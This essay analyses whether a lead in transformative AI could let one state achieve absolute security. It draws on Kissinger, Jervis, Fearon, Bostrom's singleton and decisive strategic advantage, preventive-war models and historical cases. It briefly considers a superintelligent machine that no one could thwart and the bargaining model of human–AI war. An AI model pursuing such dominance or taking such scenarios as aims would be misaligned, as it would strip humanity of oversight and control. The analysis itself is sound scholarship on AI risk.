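# Whether Transformative AI Could Make Absolute Security Attainable

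## What absolute security means and why AI reopens the question

A state has absolute security when no other actor can threaten its survival, whatever that actor intends. States usually consider themselves safe when their neighbours are friendly, are weak, or expect to lose more than they would gain by attacking, but all of these conditions can change. An old line of thought in diplomacy warns against seeking absolute security, because a state that tries to put itself beyond every threat frightens the others into arming and allying against it, and ends up in greater danger than before. Napoleonic France and the Soviet Union, with its buffer zones in eastern Europe, are familiar examples. Advanced AI puts this warning in doubt because a large enough lead in it might leave nobody able to respond.

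### Kissinger's maxim

The best-known version of the warning comes from *A World Restored* (1957) by Henry Kissinger, later US secretary of state. The book, which began as his Harvard dissertation, is a study of how the European powers made peace after Napoleon. Many of his peers thought nuclear weapons had made nineteenth-century diplomacy irrelevant, according to Classics of Strategy's *Henry Kissinger, A World Restored*. Kissinger thought the weapons had not changed world politics, and that governments still had to learn how to keep an international order stable. The debate over whether AI will change world politics more than nuclear weapons did is much the same argument.

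Kissinger calls an international order legitimate when all the major powers accept its framework, whether or not the framework is just. A revolutionary power finds the framework itself oppressive. It may sincerely feel threatened, as Kissinger grants every sovereign state does to some degree, but it differs from other states because "nothing can reassure it". Only the neutralisation of its opponent will do, so its desire for "absolute security means absolute insecurity for all the others". Diplomacy then stops working, because no concession short of surrender would be enough.

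Later in the book, writing about the Congress of Vienna (the peace conference of 1814–15), Kissinger argues that any power, not only the unusual sort in this passage, would seek absolute security if it could have everything it wanted. Absolute security would make foreign problems as manageable as domestic ones. Powers settle for less because other powers would never agree to it, so a state can get it "only through conquest". Kissinger's stable alternative is relative security, in which every member of the international order stays a little insecure and a little dissatisfied.

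This second passage matters more for AI than the famous one. Kissinger held that no freely accepted settlement can provide absolute security, not that it is impossible. If powers generally want absolute security and lack only the means, a technology that supplied the means could tempt powers that had been content with the existing order to pursue it.

### Two claims in one sentence

People who quote the maxim usually combine a causal claim, that the quest for absolute security backfires on the seeker, with a distributive claim, that everyone else is left insecure.

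Kissinger's clearest account of how seeking absolute security backfires concerns a victorious coalition that tries to keep a defeated enemy permanently weak. The defeated state never accepts the peace, so the victors have to maintain it by force. Holding the coalition together becomes an end in itself, which gives leverage to its most ruthless member, the one readiest to strike a deal with the defeated state. The effort to guarantee the enemy's weakness may therefore end up improving its position. Kissinger concludes that "The quest for absolute security leads to permanent revolution". This prediction about behaviour depends on the loser still having something to offer and a victor being willing to take it.

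The distributive claim requires much less, because it holds even if no one arms, allies or revolts. If one state can neutralise any other at will, the others survive at its discretion. This is true even if that state is kind, since their safety then depends on its staying kind.

AI might therefore make the causal claim false while leaving the distributive claim true. One state would be safe, and the others would survive only as long as it allowed them to. A government that cared only about its own survival could consider this a success, but every other state would be in the position Kissinger described and could no longer do anything about it.

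### The security dilemma

A state can alarm its neighbours without being revolutionary, or even ambitious. The political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Groups that live side by side with no authority above them worry about attack. To escape the power of others, they acquire more power of their own, which makes the others less secure and compels them to prepare for the worst, and the cycle repeats. The Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the 'Security Dilemma'?* (2022) describes the result as a tightening spiral of hostility that leaves neither side better off.

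Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) gave the standard statement of the idea that much of what a state does to protect itself makes other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without endangering the neighbors, but states have fewer measures of that kind. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy that big could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. The British saw the new German fleet as an offensive weapon aimed at them, and Jervis thinks they were right. But they often overlooked that German trade and colonies were already vulnerable to the British fleet.

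Jervis models the problem as a game in which two states each choose between restraint and arming. In the version called the Stag Hunt, the best outcome for each state is that both hold back, followed by arming while the other holds back, then both arming, and last, holding back while the other arms. Two states that trusted each other would choose restraint. But each has to allow for the other's mistakes, fears and future governments, and the worst outcome may be conquest, so each has a reason to arm anyway. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on rival railway schemes near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Britain would gain if only it built, and would be much worse off if only Russia built. If both built, both would have spent a good deal of money for nothing. The memorandum therefore favoured building, without mentioning the possibility that neither side would build.

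One way out of the spiral also limits the distributive claim. Some states are hard to conquer because of their size, their borders or the sea around them, yet pose little danger to others. Jervis calls this kind of invulnerability mostly passive and regards it as good for everyone, since a state that can survive being cheated can wait before it reacts. Invulnerability that comes from superior strength, however, gives a state a base from which to exploit others and leaves them "few hostages for its good behavior". A state with perfect defenses and no means of attack would have absolute security without making anyone else less secure. It is doubtful that an AI lead could ever take that form, since the same systems would presumably be useful for attack, but the maxim does not make it logically impossible.

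Jervis expects the more vulnerable states to grow apprehensive and acquire more arms, but in that passage he does not consider what happens if those arms make no difference. Herz openly limits his account in a similar way, saying that the dilemma arises where multiple groups live "without being organized into a higher unity". Both theories describe a world of several powers, each with some ability to respond to the others, and do not directly cover what would happen if the world were no longer like that.

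### What an AI lead might amount to

Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Like the Industrial Revolution, it could still leave the world with several powers. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, presumably including weapons design, codebreaking and AI research.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the two terms for what a lead in such technology might bring. The first, a decisive strategic advantage, means technological and other advantages large enough for their holder to achieve complete world domination. The blogger pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, traces the term to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that what counts as such an advantage depends on the situation, so a technology good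 enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might be useless for that now. Dominating the world may also be much harder than threatening to destroy it, since a dominator may have to be safe from any attack, present or future. A state that could wreck its rivals but would be wrecked in return therefore has no decisive strategic advantage.

Bostrom separates the ability to dominate from the willingness to do it. Pimpale counts an actor as having the advantage only if it has both the unilateral ability and the "plausible political will" to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while it continues to develop its own. That definition is sensible for predicting what a government will do, because a weapon that no one would ever use changes little. But Bostrom's separation is better for assessing security, because rivals have to plan around what a state could do to them, and a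 government that has no will to dominate this year may be replaced by one that does. Jervis makes the same point about ordinary states, whose leaders cannot bind their successors. The point also appears in the bargaining model of war, which treats war as a failure to reach a deal that both sides would have preferred.

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines Bostrom's older term, "singleton", as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Its powers include preventing any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and effectively controlling the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. The first power is absolute security extended to internal threats. A world government would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach of Earth, because the colonies would be outside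 powers.

A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that no one could thwart, perhaps one that people hardly noticed from day to day because it enforced only a few background conditions. Bostrom also includes a moral code, provided enough people adopted it, it told them to favour others who kept it, and they could monitor and enforce it well enough that holdouts found it in their interest to join. All these forms can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races. A singleton may still contain a great variety of independent agents with goals of their own, as a liberal state does. In a modern example from Pimpale, an enforceable treaty that set up a joint international AI project, with strong punishments for countries that defected, would give the project's collective leadership a decisive strategic advantage.

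This breadth affects both halves of Kissinger's maxim. Kissinger observes that a domestic order rests on the preponderant power of authority and an international order on a balance of forces. A singleton would make the whole world a domestic order in this sense. If one state created it by force, the other states would be its subjects, and the distributive claim would hold in full. If states built it together, they would share in the authority that made them safe, and it would be harder to say who "all the others" were. They could still be outvoted, or betrayed by the people in charge, so how far the claim still applied would depend on the singleton's constitution. On the route to a singleton, Bostrom warns of costs and risks if one nation tries to create one by force in a multipolar world "where opposing agencies have significant powers". This is nearly the causal claim, but it makes explicit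 that the claim depends on opponents having significant power.

### Four conditions for the quest to backfire

Governments are already competing for a lead in AI, though few officials would describe their aim as absolute security. In *National Insecurity of AI* (2024), the political scientist Graham Allison reported that the American national security community agreed almost unanimously that the United States must remain the leader in AI, and that Xi Jinping had a similar ambition for China. Allison wrote that both countries were competing for supremacy, "whatever that means". In January 2026 the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced a strategy to "accelerate America's military AI dominance". The Kroc Institute, a centre for peace studies at the University of Notre Dame, quotes that phrase and questions whether such a race will bring more safety.

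Kissinger returned to the subject late in life in an essay he co-wrote, which Eric Vandenbroeck reposted as *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. The essay attributes the survival of the order among nation-states partly to "the inherent equality of the players". It also suggests that anyone who acquired superintelligent AI might logically want, first of all, to make sure nobody else got it, and that each side might reasonably assume the other was thinking the same. Any leading state might then become the kind of revolutionary power Kissinger described in 1957.

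For the quest to backfire through the reactions of other states, four things have to be true:

1. Rivals exist.
2. They notice what the seeker is doing.
3. They can act effectively against it.
4. They can act before the advantage is complete.

The hypothesis to be tested is that the old result depended on all four conditions, and that a large enough lead in AI, or a singleton, could remove at least one. These conditions cover only dangers from rivals, so a state might meet none of them and still lose control of its own AI, or fall to a coup by the people who run that AI.

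The conditions can fail in very different ways. A singleton would have no rivals, but a state that tried to become one by force would face many along the way. If rivals remain but cannot act, the state seeking absolute security may be safe, though the distributive claim then applies fully to those rivals.

Noticing a military buildup used to be fairly easy, since a fleet takes years to build and shipyards are hard to hide. AI progress is harder to see from outside. According to the essay in Vandenbroeck's repost, companies and countries will stop publishing their research or deliberately publish misleading work. But secrecy can itself reveal a project. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov concluded that the Americans must be making an atomic bomb after he noticed that American and British papers on fission had suddenly stopped appearing.

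A weaker state can act effectively against a stronger one without defeating it, so long as it can inflict harm that the stronger state will not accept. Nuclear weapons are the cheapest known way to do that. It therefore matters greatly whether AI could erode the nuclear deterrents on which the present order rests, a question Kissinger and Allison raise in *The Path to AI Arms Control*.

Timing is perhaps the least settled of the four. *Genesis*, Kissinger's book with the technologists Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie, describes an existential security dilemma in the "years, months, weeks, and days" before the first superintelligence arrives. The blogger Bayesian Investor (2024) finds the phrase suspicious because it suggests a threshold sharp enough to fall on a particular day. This is a good objection. If no such day exists, neither the seeker nor its rivals can be sure when the seeker's advantage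 will be complete, so the rivals don't know how long they have left to act.

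## Why the quest backfires, and whether that requires rivals of similar strength

Rivals can spoil a state's bid for absolute security in two main ways. They can arm and ally against that state, which political scientists call balancing. Or one of them can start a preventive war, attacking now because it expects to be weaker later. Rivals need some power to do either, but they can be much weaker than the state they oppose.

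### Balancing

The modern theory of balancing comes from the political scientist Kenneth Waltz. Like Herz, Waltz starts from the lack of any authority above states, which the think tank Defense Priorities (2024) gives as the reason states arm. Christensen and Snyder point out in *Chain gangs and passed bucks* that Waltz's theory concerns the international system as a whole. It explains why balances of power keep forming, but it is much less useful for predicting what a particular state will do about a particular threat, or how soon.

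In the past, states that were slow to unite against a stronger one often still managed to stop it. Three coalitions against Napoleon fell apart before he was defeated, partly because their members wanted different things and partly because each was tempted to leave the fighting to the others. Jervis still thinks that fear holds coalitions together better than hope of gain does, which is why alliances of near equals usually defend the existing order. But a coalition against a state with a fast-growing AI lead might not have time to fail and try again.

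Stephen Walt argued in *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power* (1985) that states should act early against a potential hegemon, because letting it grow too strong risks their own survival. He wrote that allying with the hegemon means "placing one's trust in its continued benevolence", and that it is safer to join states that could not easily dominate their allies. In *The Origins of Alliances*, he later studied Middle Eastern alliances between 1955 and 1979 and found that states allied against threats more often than with them. He concluded that states balance against threats and not simply against power.

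This distinction could matter a lot for AI. If states balance against power, a large AI lead would be enough to provoke a coalition. If they balance against threats, a leader that seemed friendly, or whose lead seemed mostly commercial, could get much further before others combined against it. Some states might not resist at all. The political scientist Randall Schweller argues in *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994) that states often join the stronger side in the hope of gain, and a leader with new medicines and rapid growth to share would have plenty to offer them. So a state seeking absolute security has some chance of avoiding a hostile coalition, especially if it moves quickly.

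### Preventive war as a commitment problem

Speed makes the other danger worse, and the reason depends on why states fight at all. Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that the security dilemma alone does not explain this. War destroys things that both sides value, so there should be some deal that both would prefer to fighting. In an example from the LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, Strongland has an 80% chance of beating Weakville. If they divide whatever they are disputing roughly 80 to 20, each gets about what it could expect from fighting, without the destruction.

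Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational states might fail to make such a deal. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which a state that will be stronger later cannot commit now to not exploiting that strength. The LessWrong essay argues that both problems, especially the second, create a significant risk of war in the period before one state develops superintelligence.

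In Fearon's analysis, preventive war is a commitment problem. The declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger, even if it does not expect an attack. Nor does it have to think the rival is unusually greedy, since the two states in the model understand each other's motives perfectly and would both like to avoid the costs of war.

Fearon's example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Russia might have liked to promise that it would not push too hard in the Balkans, where Germany's ally Austria was vulnerable. But a stronger Russia could have broken the promise and Austria would have had to accept it, so Germany had little reason to trust such a promise. Fearon thinks this reasoning made German leaders more willing to risk war, but did not cause the war by itself, because they seem to have hoped that Russia would back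 down.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition for this kind of war. A rising state can offer its rival everything at stake this year, but for later years it can credibly promise only what it could not take by force. If the offer and the promise together are worth less than what the rival can secure by fighting now, the rival fights. This requires a large and rapid shift in power. If both states are very patient and war destroys a fifth of what they are disputing, the rival fights if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than 25 percentage points. If war destroys half, no fall is large enough to make the rival fight.

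### A worked threshold

A simple case shows how weak a rival can be and still choose war. Two states dispute a good worth 1 a year, and both value a benefit next year at nine-tenths of the same benefit this year (a discount factor of 0.9). The whole stream is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The rival has the good now but expects the leader to take all of it from next year onwards.

If the rival does nothing, it gets 1. If it fights, it has a chance p of keeping the good permanently, and it pays a cost c whether it wins or loses, so it can expect 10p − c. It therefore fights if

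10p − c > 1, or p > (1 + c)/10.

The rival fights if its chance of winning is above 15% when c is 0.5, or above 50% when c is 4. When c is 9 or more, it never fights, because even certain victory would leave it no better off than a year of peace followed by total loss.

If the rival could rely on a promise from the leader to leave it a fifth of the good from next year on, peace would be worth 2.8 to it, and with c at 0.5 it would fight only if it had at least a 33% chance of winning. But it has no reason to rely on such a promise.

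A rival can expect to lose everything even if the leader will not become invincible. In Fearon's model, the stronger side demands as much as the weaker side will give up without a fight. If c is 4 and the rival will have a 40% chance of winning next year, fighting then would be worth 4 − 4 = 0 to the rival, so it would give up everything. If its chance this year is 51%, it does better to fight now. This result is extreme because the model gives the leader all the bargaining power, but it shows that two fairly equal states can go to war over a modest change in their odds.

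The basic calculation also assumes that the rival knows when the leader's advantage will become complete. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance of this happening each year, and that until then the rival's chance of winning stays the same. Waiting is now worth about 1.8, and the rival needs a 23% chance of winning instead of 15%. If the annual chance is only 10%, waiting is worth about 5.3 and the rival needs a 58% chance of winning. So doubt about how close the leader is to a complete advantage restrains its rivals and gives the leader a reason to hide its progress.

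Doubt about who would win could also make war more likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that no one can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles. Two states might therefore go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning.

Defeat may also be much worse than losing the good. Suppose the rival loses a further 10 if it is defeated, perhaps because the victor destroys its cities. With c at 0.5, the rival now fights only if its chance of winning is above 57.5%. But suppose it expects the leader to inflict the same loss next year even if it submits. Then it fights if its chance of winning is above 12.5%. The prospect of destruction therefore deters a rival only if it expects to avoid destruction by submitting.

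None of these numbers is a prediction. Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that the conditions Fearon identified are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker, but Powell shows that a faction in power may choose war because winning would help it stay there, even when the state as a whole would do better to settle.

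### Why the danger peaks at an intermediate lead

As a lead grows, the rival has more to fear from the future, and so more reason to fight, but less chance of winning. The danger is greatest when the lead is intermediate, because the rival then foresees total loss and can still strike effectively.

The table illustrates this with invented odds. The cost of war is 0.5 throughout. The leader makes its best possible offer, letting the rival have the whole good this year. From next year, the leader leaves the rival only what the rival could expect to get by fighting.

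| Stage of the lead | Rival's chance of winning now | Its chance next year | Value of peace to the rival | Value of fighting now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lead | 50% | 50% | 5.05 | 4.5 |
| Modest | 40% | 35% | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| About to become overwhelming | 30% | 5% | 1 | 2.5 |
| Already overwhelming | 5% | 5% | 1 | 0 |

The rival chooses war only in the third row. It is weaker there than in the first two rows, but it is about to become much weaker.

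The peak depends on how fast the lead grows as well as how large it is. With the same cost of war, a rival that started with even odds and lost five percentage points a year would never find fighting worthwhile and would concede gradually. If it expected to lose seven points in the first year, it would fight at once. A state seeking absolute security can therefore reduce the risk of preventive war by rising slowly, but this gives other states more time to balance against it.

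The leader may be tempted to attack at this stage too. Powell describes a second route to war, in which a state can deter its rival, but paying for deterrence indefinitely would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. President Eisenhower considered this choice in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. He wrote to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that the cost of staying ahead might drive the United States to war or to "some form of dictatorial government". In that case, Eisenhower thought, the country would have to consider whether it had a duty to future generations to start the war at the best moment it could find.

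There is some support for the idea that the danger of war falls again when one side is far ahead. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the bargaining model to conflict between humans and AI systems, but only within a wide "middle" range of AI power. Much weaker systems would pose little risk. The model would not apply to much stronger ones, just as it does not apply to a person stepping on an anthill, because the stronger side loses almost nothing by fighting. The same should be true of states if one were ever that far ahead, though the weaker side would not necessarily be safer.

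No one has observed such a peak with AI, and rivals might pass through the dangerous middle stage without acting. Rendall and colleagues suggest that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make preventive war less likely. They expect the risk to be higher if a rival's leading AI systems were plainly in an intelligence explosion, with AI rapidly improving AI.

### Whether the rival has to be an equal

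The quest for absolute security may backfire even when rivals are much weaker, so a large lead doesn't necessarily make it safe. Under the threshold described earlier, a rival that expects to lose five wars out of six may still fight. Weak states can also balance against the leader by forming a strong coalition.

A weak state can also make the quest backfire, even if it has no chance of winning a war. Suppose the leader would gain at most 10 units by dominating its rival, but the rival has a 5% chance of inflicting a loss of more than 200. On average, the leader would then lose more than it gained by trying. A small force would be enough if some of it might survive and the damage would be severe enough.

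The quest therefore backfires only if there is rough parity, in the loose sense that rivals can still resist or punish the strongest state even if they are weaker. A rival that can do neither is not an obstacle, even if it has a large army or economy.

A state facing certain defeat may gain nothing by fighting or retaliating, so its threats may not be believable. But states do fight losing wars. Fearon suggests that a small state or group may do so to gain a reputation for being hard to subjugate, citing Finland against the Soviet Union and the Chechens against Russia. Finland refused to hand over some tiny islands in 1939 largely because it feared Stalin would use them to demand more. The refusal led to the Winter War, which was costly for both sides.

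Credible resistance also gives a declining state less reason to attack early. Fearon observes that such a state would not need to fight now if it could commit itself to fighting later instead of accepting its rival's new demands. A state with a reliable means of retaliation is in a similar position. It can let another state pull ahead because it will still be able to refuse the worst demands. But if the leading state starts to develop a way to disable that means of retaliation, the weaker state again has a reason to strike while it can.

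### Offence, defence and reassurance

How much strength a weaker state needs depends largely on two variables Jervis identified. The first is whether it is easier to attack or to defend. When defence has the advantage, a small state can hold off a large one, or inflict losses that outweigh the gains of conquest. Jervis calls fortifications in some periods a "great equalizer", like the .45-calibre pistol in the American West. Nuclear weapons have a similar effect even though defence against them is impossible, because an attacker would be destroyed in return. When offence has the advantage, a much smaller lead in strength may be decisive.

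The second variable is whether states can tell offensive weapons and policies from defensive ones. If they can, a peaceful state can arm without frightening its neighbours, and an aggressor's preparations give some warning. Combining the two variables gives four possible worlds:

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Cannot tell them apart** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states behave like aggressors | A security dilemma, but states may find compatible policies |
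| **Can tell them apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible | Doubly stable |

Jervis thinks most of history comes closest to the top right. AI probably belongs somewhere in the top row, since it would be hard to tell from outside whether a data centre was working on vaccines or weapons. It is much less clear which side of the row AI belongs on.

Leaders' beliefs about whether offence has the advantage may matter as much as whether it does. In 1914 leaders on both sides thought offence had a large advantage and that moving first could be decisive. They were wrong, because trenches and machine guns favoured defence. Fearon adds that "offensive advantage" can mean different things. If attacking first improves a state's chance of winning, peaceful bargains become harder to sustain. But if a new technology mainly makes total victory and total defeat more likely, and stalemate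 less likely, it may discourage war between states that care most about survival.

These variables allow for the more hopeful reply that a stronger state can reassure a weaker one. Jervis's best example is the naval agreement that the United States and Japan made in 1922. Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States promised not to fortify its Pacific islands. Without strong bases there, the American fleet would have had great difficulty attacking Japan. A Japanese diplomat later described his country's principle as having "a strength insufficient for attack and adequate for defense".

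So inequality does not have to be frightening. But Japan relied on more than American goodwill. It kept enough ships to defend its home waters, and the United States gave up something it would have needed for an attack. The reassurance was still fragile. In 1930 a Japanese spokesman objected that the United States would not let Japan have 70% of American heavy cruiser strength instead of 60%, because the difference seemed to keep an American attack possible. By 1941 Japan was trying to expand into Malaya and the Dutch East Indies, and Jervis considers the dilemma insoluble from then on.

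Fearon's model allows for the same kind of reassurance. A rising state may benefit from limiting its new strength, or transferring some of it to its rival, if that prevents an attack. In classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory sometimes let others make compensating gains for this reason. An AI leader could in principle share its technology or accept limits on developing it. But its rivals would have to end up with some power that the leader could not easily take back, and the leader would then be settling for relative security.

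## What happened when one power had no equal

If seeking absolute security backfires only when rivals can resist or punish the state that seeks it, it should have worked in the past wherever rivals could do neither. History has few clear cases of rivals that weak. In two of the most famous examples, the American nuclear monopoly and American primacy after the Cold War, rivals were more able to resist or punish the United States than they appeared.

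### How often balances failed

Most theories of the balance of power rest on the history of modern Europe, where several states tried to dominate the continent and none succeeded for long. Waltz thought the pattern was universal, and wrote in 1993 that "hegemony leads to balance" and had done so for as many centuries as we can contemplate. *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), by William Wohlforth and eight other scholars, tests this claim against older and non-European cases. A companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth 2007), presents eight case studies, from the Assyrian empire of the ninth century BC to East Asia in the nineteenth century AD. They include Greece and Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, China before its unification, and the Americas from 1400 to 1800.

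The results depend partly on what counts as domination. Even the Roman Empire had neighbours it did not control, including the Parthian Empire to the east, so requiring total control would leave no cases to study. Kaufman and colleagues therefore class a system as hierarchic if one state dominates most of it politically and militarily. They say a state is balancing only if it is trying to check the one power that might dominate the whole system, so allying with that power against a hated neighbour counts as bandwagoning.

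They found that the outcome "over and over again is hegemony, not balance". This alone would have refuted the theory, but they also looked at whether states had tried to balance and been unlucky. Most attempts were feeble. Hui, in *How Tilly's State Formation Paradigm is Revolutionizing the Study of Chinese State-making*, says that all eight systems showed weak balancing against hegemony. The political scientist Daniel Nexon reviewed four books on the subject in 2009 and came to a similar view. His *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* says that the stronger versions of the theory could not survive the evidence, though a weaker version might.

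Kaufman and colleagues suggest several reasons for these failures. Each state would rather let others do the fighting, and when several powers are ambitious, stopping one may help another. Copying a rival's reforms is difficult when powerful people at home would lose from them. Balances often survived because new powers came in from outside, as Russia and the United States did in Europe. A state that dominated a global system would face no newcomers of this kind, because no powers would be outside it.

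The causal half of Kissinger's maxim is therefore less reliable than its fame suggests. States have often become dominant without provoking a coalition that could stop them, though this does not establish whether they were safe afterward.

### Qin and the unification of China

The most complete case is the unification of China in 221 BC. Victoria Tin-bor Hui's *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004) dates the ancient Chinese system of states from 656 BC. For its first three centuries, the system behaved much as Waltz would expect. Chu, Qi, Jin, Wu and Wei each rose and tried to dominate the others, but a coalition, a neighbour or the cost of expansion ended each attempt.

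Qin, in the far west, was one of the weaker great powers. From 356 BC its rulers built an administration that reached individual households. They gave land to the male population, taxed nearly everything above subsistence, conscripted soldiers and rewarded them for victories. Before these reforms Qin had started only 7% of the wars involving great powers. Afterwards it started 51 of 95 (54%) and won 47 of those 51.

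Qin's opponents responded jointly to these 51 wars only eight times. Qin defeated or broke up five of the coalitions. The other three beat Qin, but not badly enough to stop its rise.

Hui gives several reasons for the weak response. The other six states were busy attacking each other, and these attacks accounted for 27 of the 95 wars. Qin was also not obviously the main threat. Qi looked more dangerous for decades, and Qin did not catch up with it until 288 BC. Qin then joined in turning the balancing strategy against Qi, and became unmistakably the state to fear only after a coalition had devastated Qi in 284 BC. By then most of the other states had suffered serious defeats.

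Qin also worked hard to keep its enemies apart. In 312 BC it was weaker than either Chu or Qi, which were allies. Its king offered Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about half a kilometre) to break the alliance. Chu agreed, but Qin gave it only 6 *li*. Chu attacked angrily and lost 600 *li* of its own land. When Qin won battles, it killed enemy soldiers in large numbers so that the losers could not recover in time for the next war.

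By 257 BC Qin held about half the territory in the system, and the other six states combined could no longer match it. Even so, a coalition under a single commander drove Qin's army back ten years later. Qin bribed officials in Wei to spread a rumour that the commander wanted the throne, and the king of Wei dismissed him. No effective coalition formed again. The strategist Li Si then advised Qin's king to abandon gradual expansion and conquer the other states quickly, before they could recover and unite. Qin conquered Han in 230 BC, Zhao in 228, Wei in 225, Chu in 223, Yan in 222 and Qi in 221.

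The first of the four conditions for the quest to backfire was present throughout, since Qin had rivals until the end. For most of the period, those rivals could also have acted effectively, but they failed to notice the danger and act before it was too late. Qin started without an overwhelming lead and gained one while its rivals, together, were still strong enough to prevent it.

Hui contrasts Qin's rise with that of Napoleonic France, whose new methods of mobilisation were revolutionary enough to alarm everyone. Qin's reforms were mostly more thorough versions of what other states had already tried, and for decades it could plausibly claim only to want its place among the great powers back. A rising state may therefore be able to escape balancing if its reforms and aims look ordinary.

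After 221 BC, none of the states that had competed with Qin remained to threaten it. The victors killed many members of the conquered royal families and moved noble and wealthy households to the capital, according to The American Interest's *How China Was Ruled* (2008). The state also imposed collective punishment and pervasive surveillance. If force and administration could make a ruler safe, these measures should have protected the First Emperor.

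The Qin dynasty lasted fifteen years. The emperor kept expanding his territory, north into the Ordos region and south into what is now Guangdong and Guangxi, and to do so he taxed his subjects and conscripted them as soldiers and labourers. Obeying the state could mean starvation or death, so, as Hui puts it, people had little left to risk by rebelling. When the emperor died, revolts broke out across the empire. The rebels revived all six of the kingdoms Qin had conquered, and an army under a general from Chu did much of the fighting that had destroyed the dynasty by 206 BC.

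Balancing by other states had stopped working against Qin, but expansion still had harmful consequences for it. The total mobilisation and extreme punishment that Qin had used to defeat foreign rivals also gave ordinary people a reason to revolt. In this sense, Qin's pursuit of absolute security did backfire, through opposition at home that did not depend on foreign rivals.

Dominance itself may not have destroyed Qin, since the Han dynasty took over much of its administrative machinery and lasted, with one interruption, for about four centuries. In an interview for Sinica Podcast's *To Rule All Under Heaven*, the historian Andrew Meyer discusses why the radical version of Qin's system survived only fifteen years and how the Han retreated from it. A more moderate First Emperor might have founded a lasting dynasty. Whether Qin's quest for security failed also depends on whose security was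 at stake, because the unified empire returned under new rulers but the family that had created it lost everything.

Rome dominated its own region for far longer. Its emperors still had to deal with Parthia and the German tribes, and they also had to fear their own armies. Four men held the throne in AD 69.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until August 1949. This is the closest historical parallel to a sudden lead in a decisive technology, and the United States neither conquered the Soviet Union nor prevented it from catching up.

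One reason is that there were very few bombs. The historian David Alan Rosenberg gives the figures up to 1948 in *The Origins of Overkill* (1983), and the 1949 figure comes from data the US Department of Energy later declassified.

| Date | American atomic bombs |
|---|---|
| End of 1945 | 2 |
| July 1946 | 9 |
| July 1947 | 13 |
| July 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | About 170 |

The force was even weaker than these numbers suggest. Through mid-1948 all the bombs were stored unassembled, and Rosenberg says that putting one together took 39 men more than two days. Only about 30 bombers could carry the bombs. The size of the stockpile was so secret that President Truman did not officially learn it until April 1947.

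The American government first offered to give up the monopoly by agreement. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, starting with the uranium mines, and would inspect the rest. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the controls were working.

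Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and arrange controls afterwards. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan failed in the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Baruch Plan would have created something like a singleton for one technology. It failed at least partly because of a commitment problem. Under the American proposal, the Soviet Union would have opened itself to inspection and given up its own programme while the United States still had bombs. If the arrangement had then collapsed, only the Americans would have had both the weapons and the experience of making them. Under the Soviet proposal, the Americans would have given up their advantage in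 return for a promise they could not yet check. Modern proposals for international control of AI also have to specify who gives up what first. Lack of trust may not have been the only obstacle, however. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and he probably would not have accepted any plan that left him without one.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to use its atomic monopoly while it lasted. In *The Atomic Bomb and the Prevention of War* (1946), he argued for a world government with a monopoly of armed force, and for putting heavy pressure on the Soviet Union to join. Over the next two years he was willing to back that pressure with a threat of war. Russell expected the Soviet leaders to give in. But in a 1959 BBC interview, when he was a leading campaigner for nuclear disarmament, he admitted that you can't make such a threat unless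 you are prepared to have your bluff called.

Russell's argument was not foolish. If two nuclear-armed powers were likely to fight eventually, an earlier war, when only one side had bombs and only a few of them, would kill far fewer people. The argument depended on how likely the later war was, and Russell seems to have been too pessimistic, since the United States and the Soviet Union never fought it. He also assumed that the United States could carry out the threat.

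American planners were much less sure. In May 1949 a committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%. It did not expect the attack to make the Soviet Union surrender or to prevent the Soviet army from advancing quickly into western Europe. The United States had demobilised most of its army after 1945, so it had few forces to stop such an advance. The Soviet Union could not reach American cities, but it could retaliate by overrunning the countries the United States most wanted to protect.

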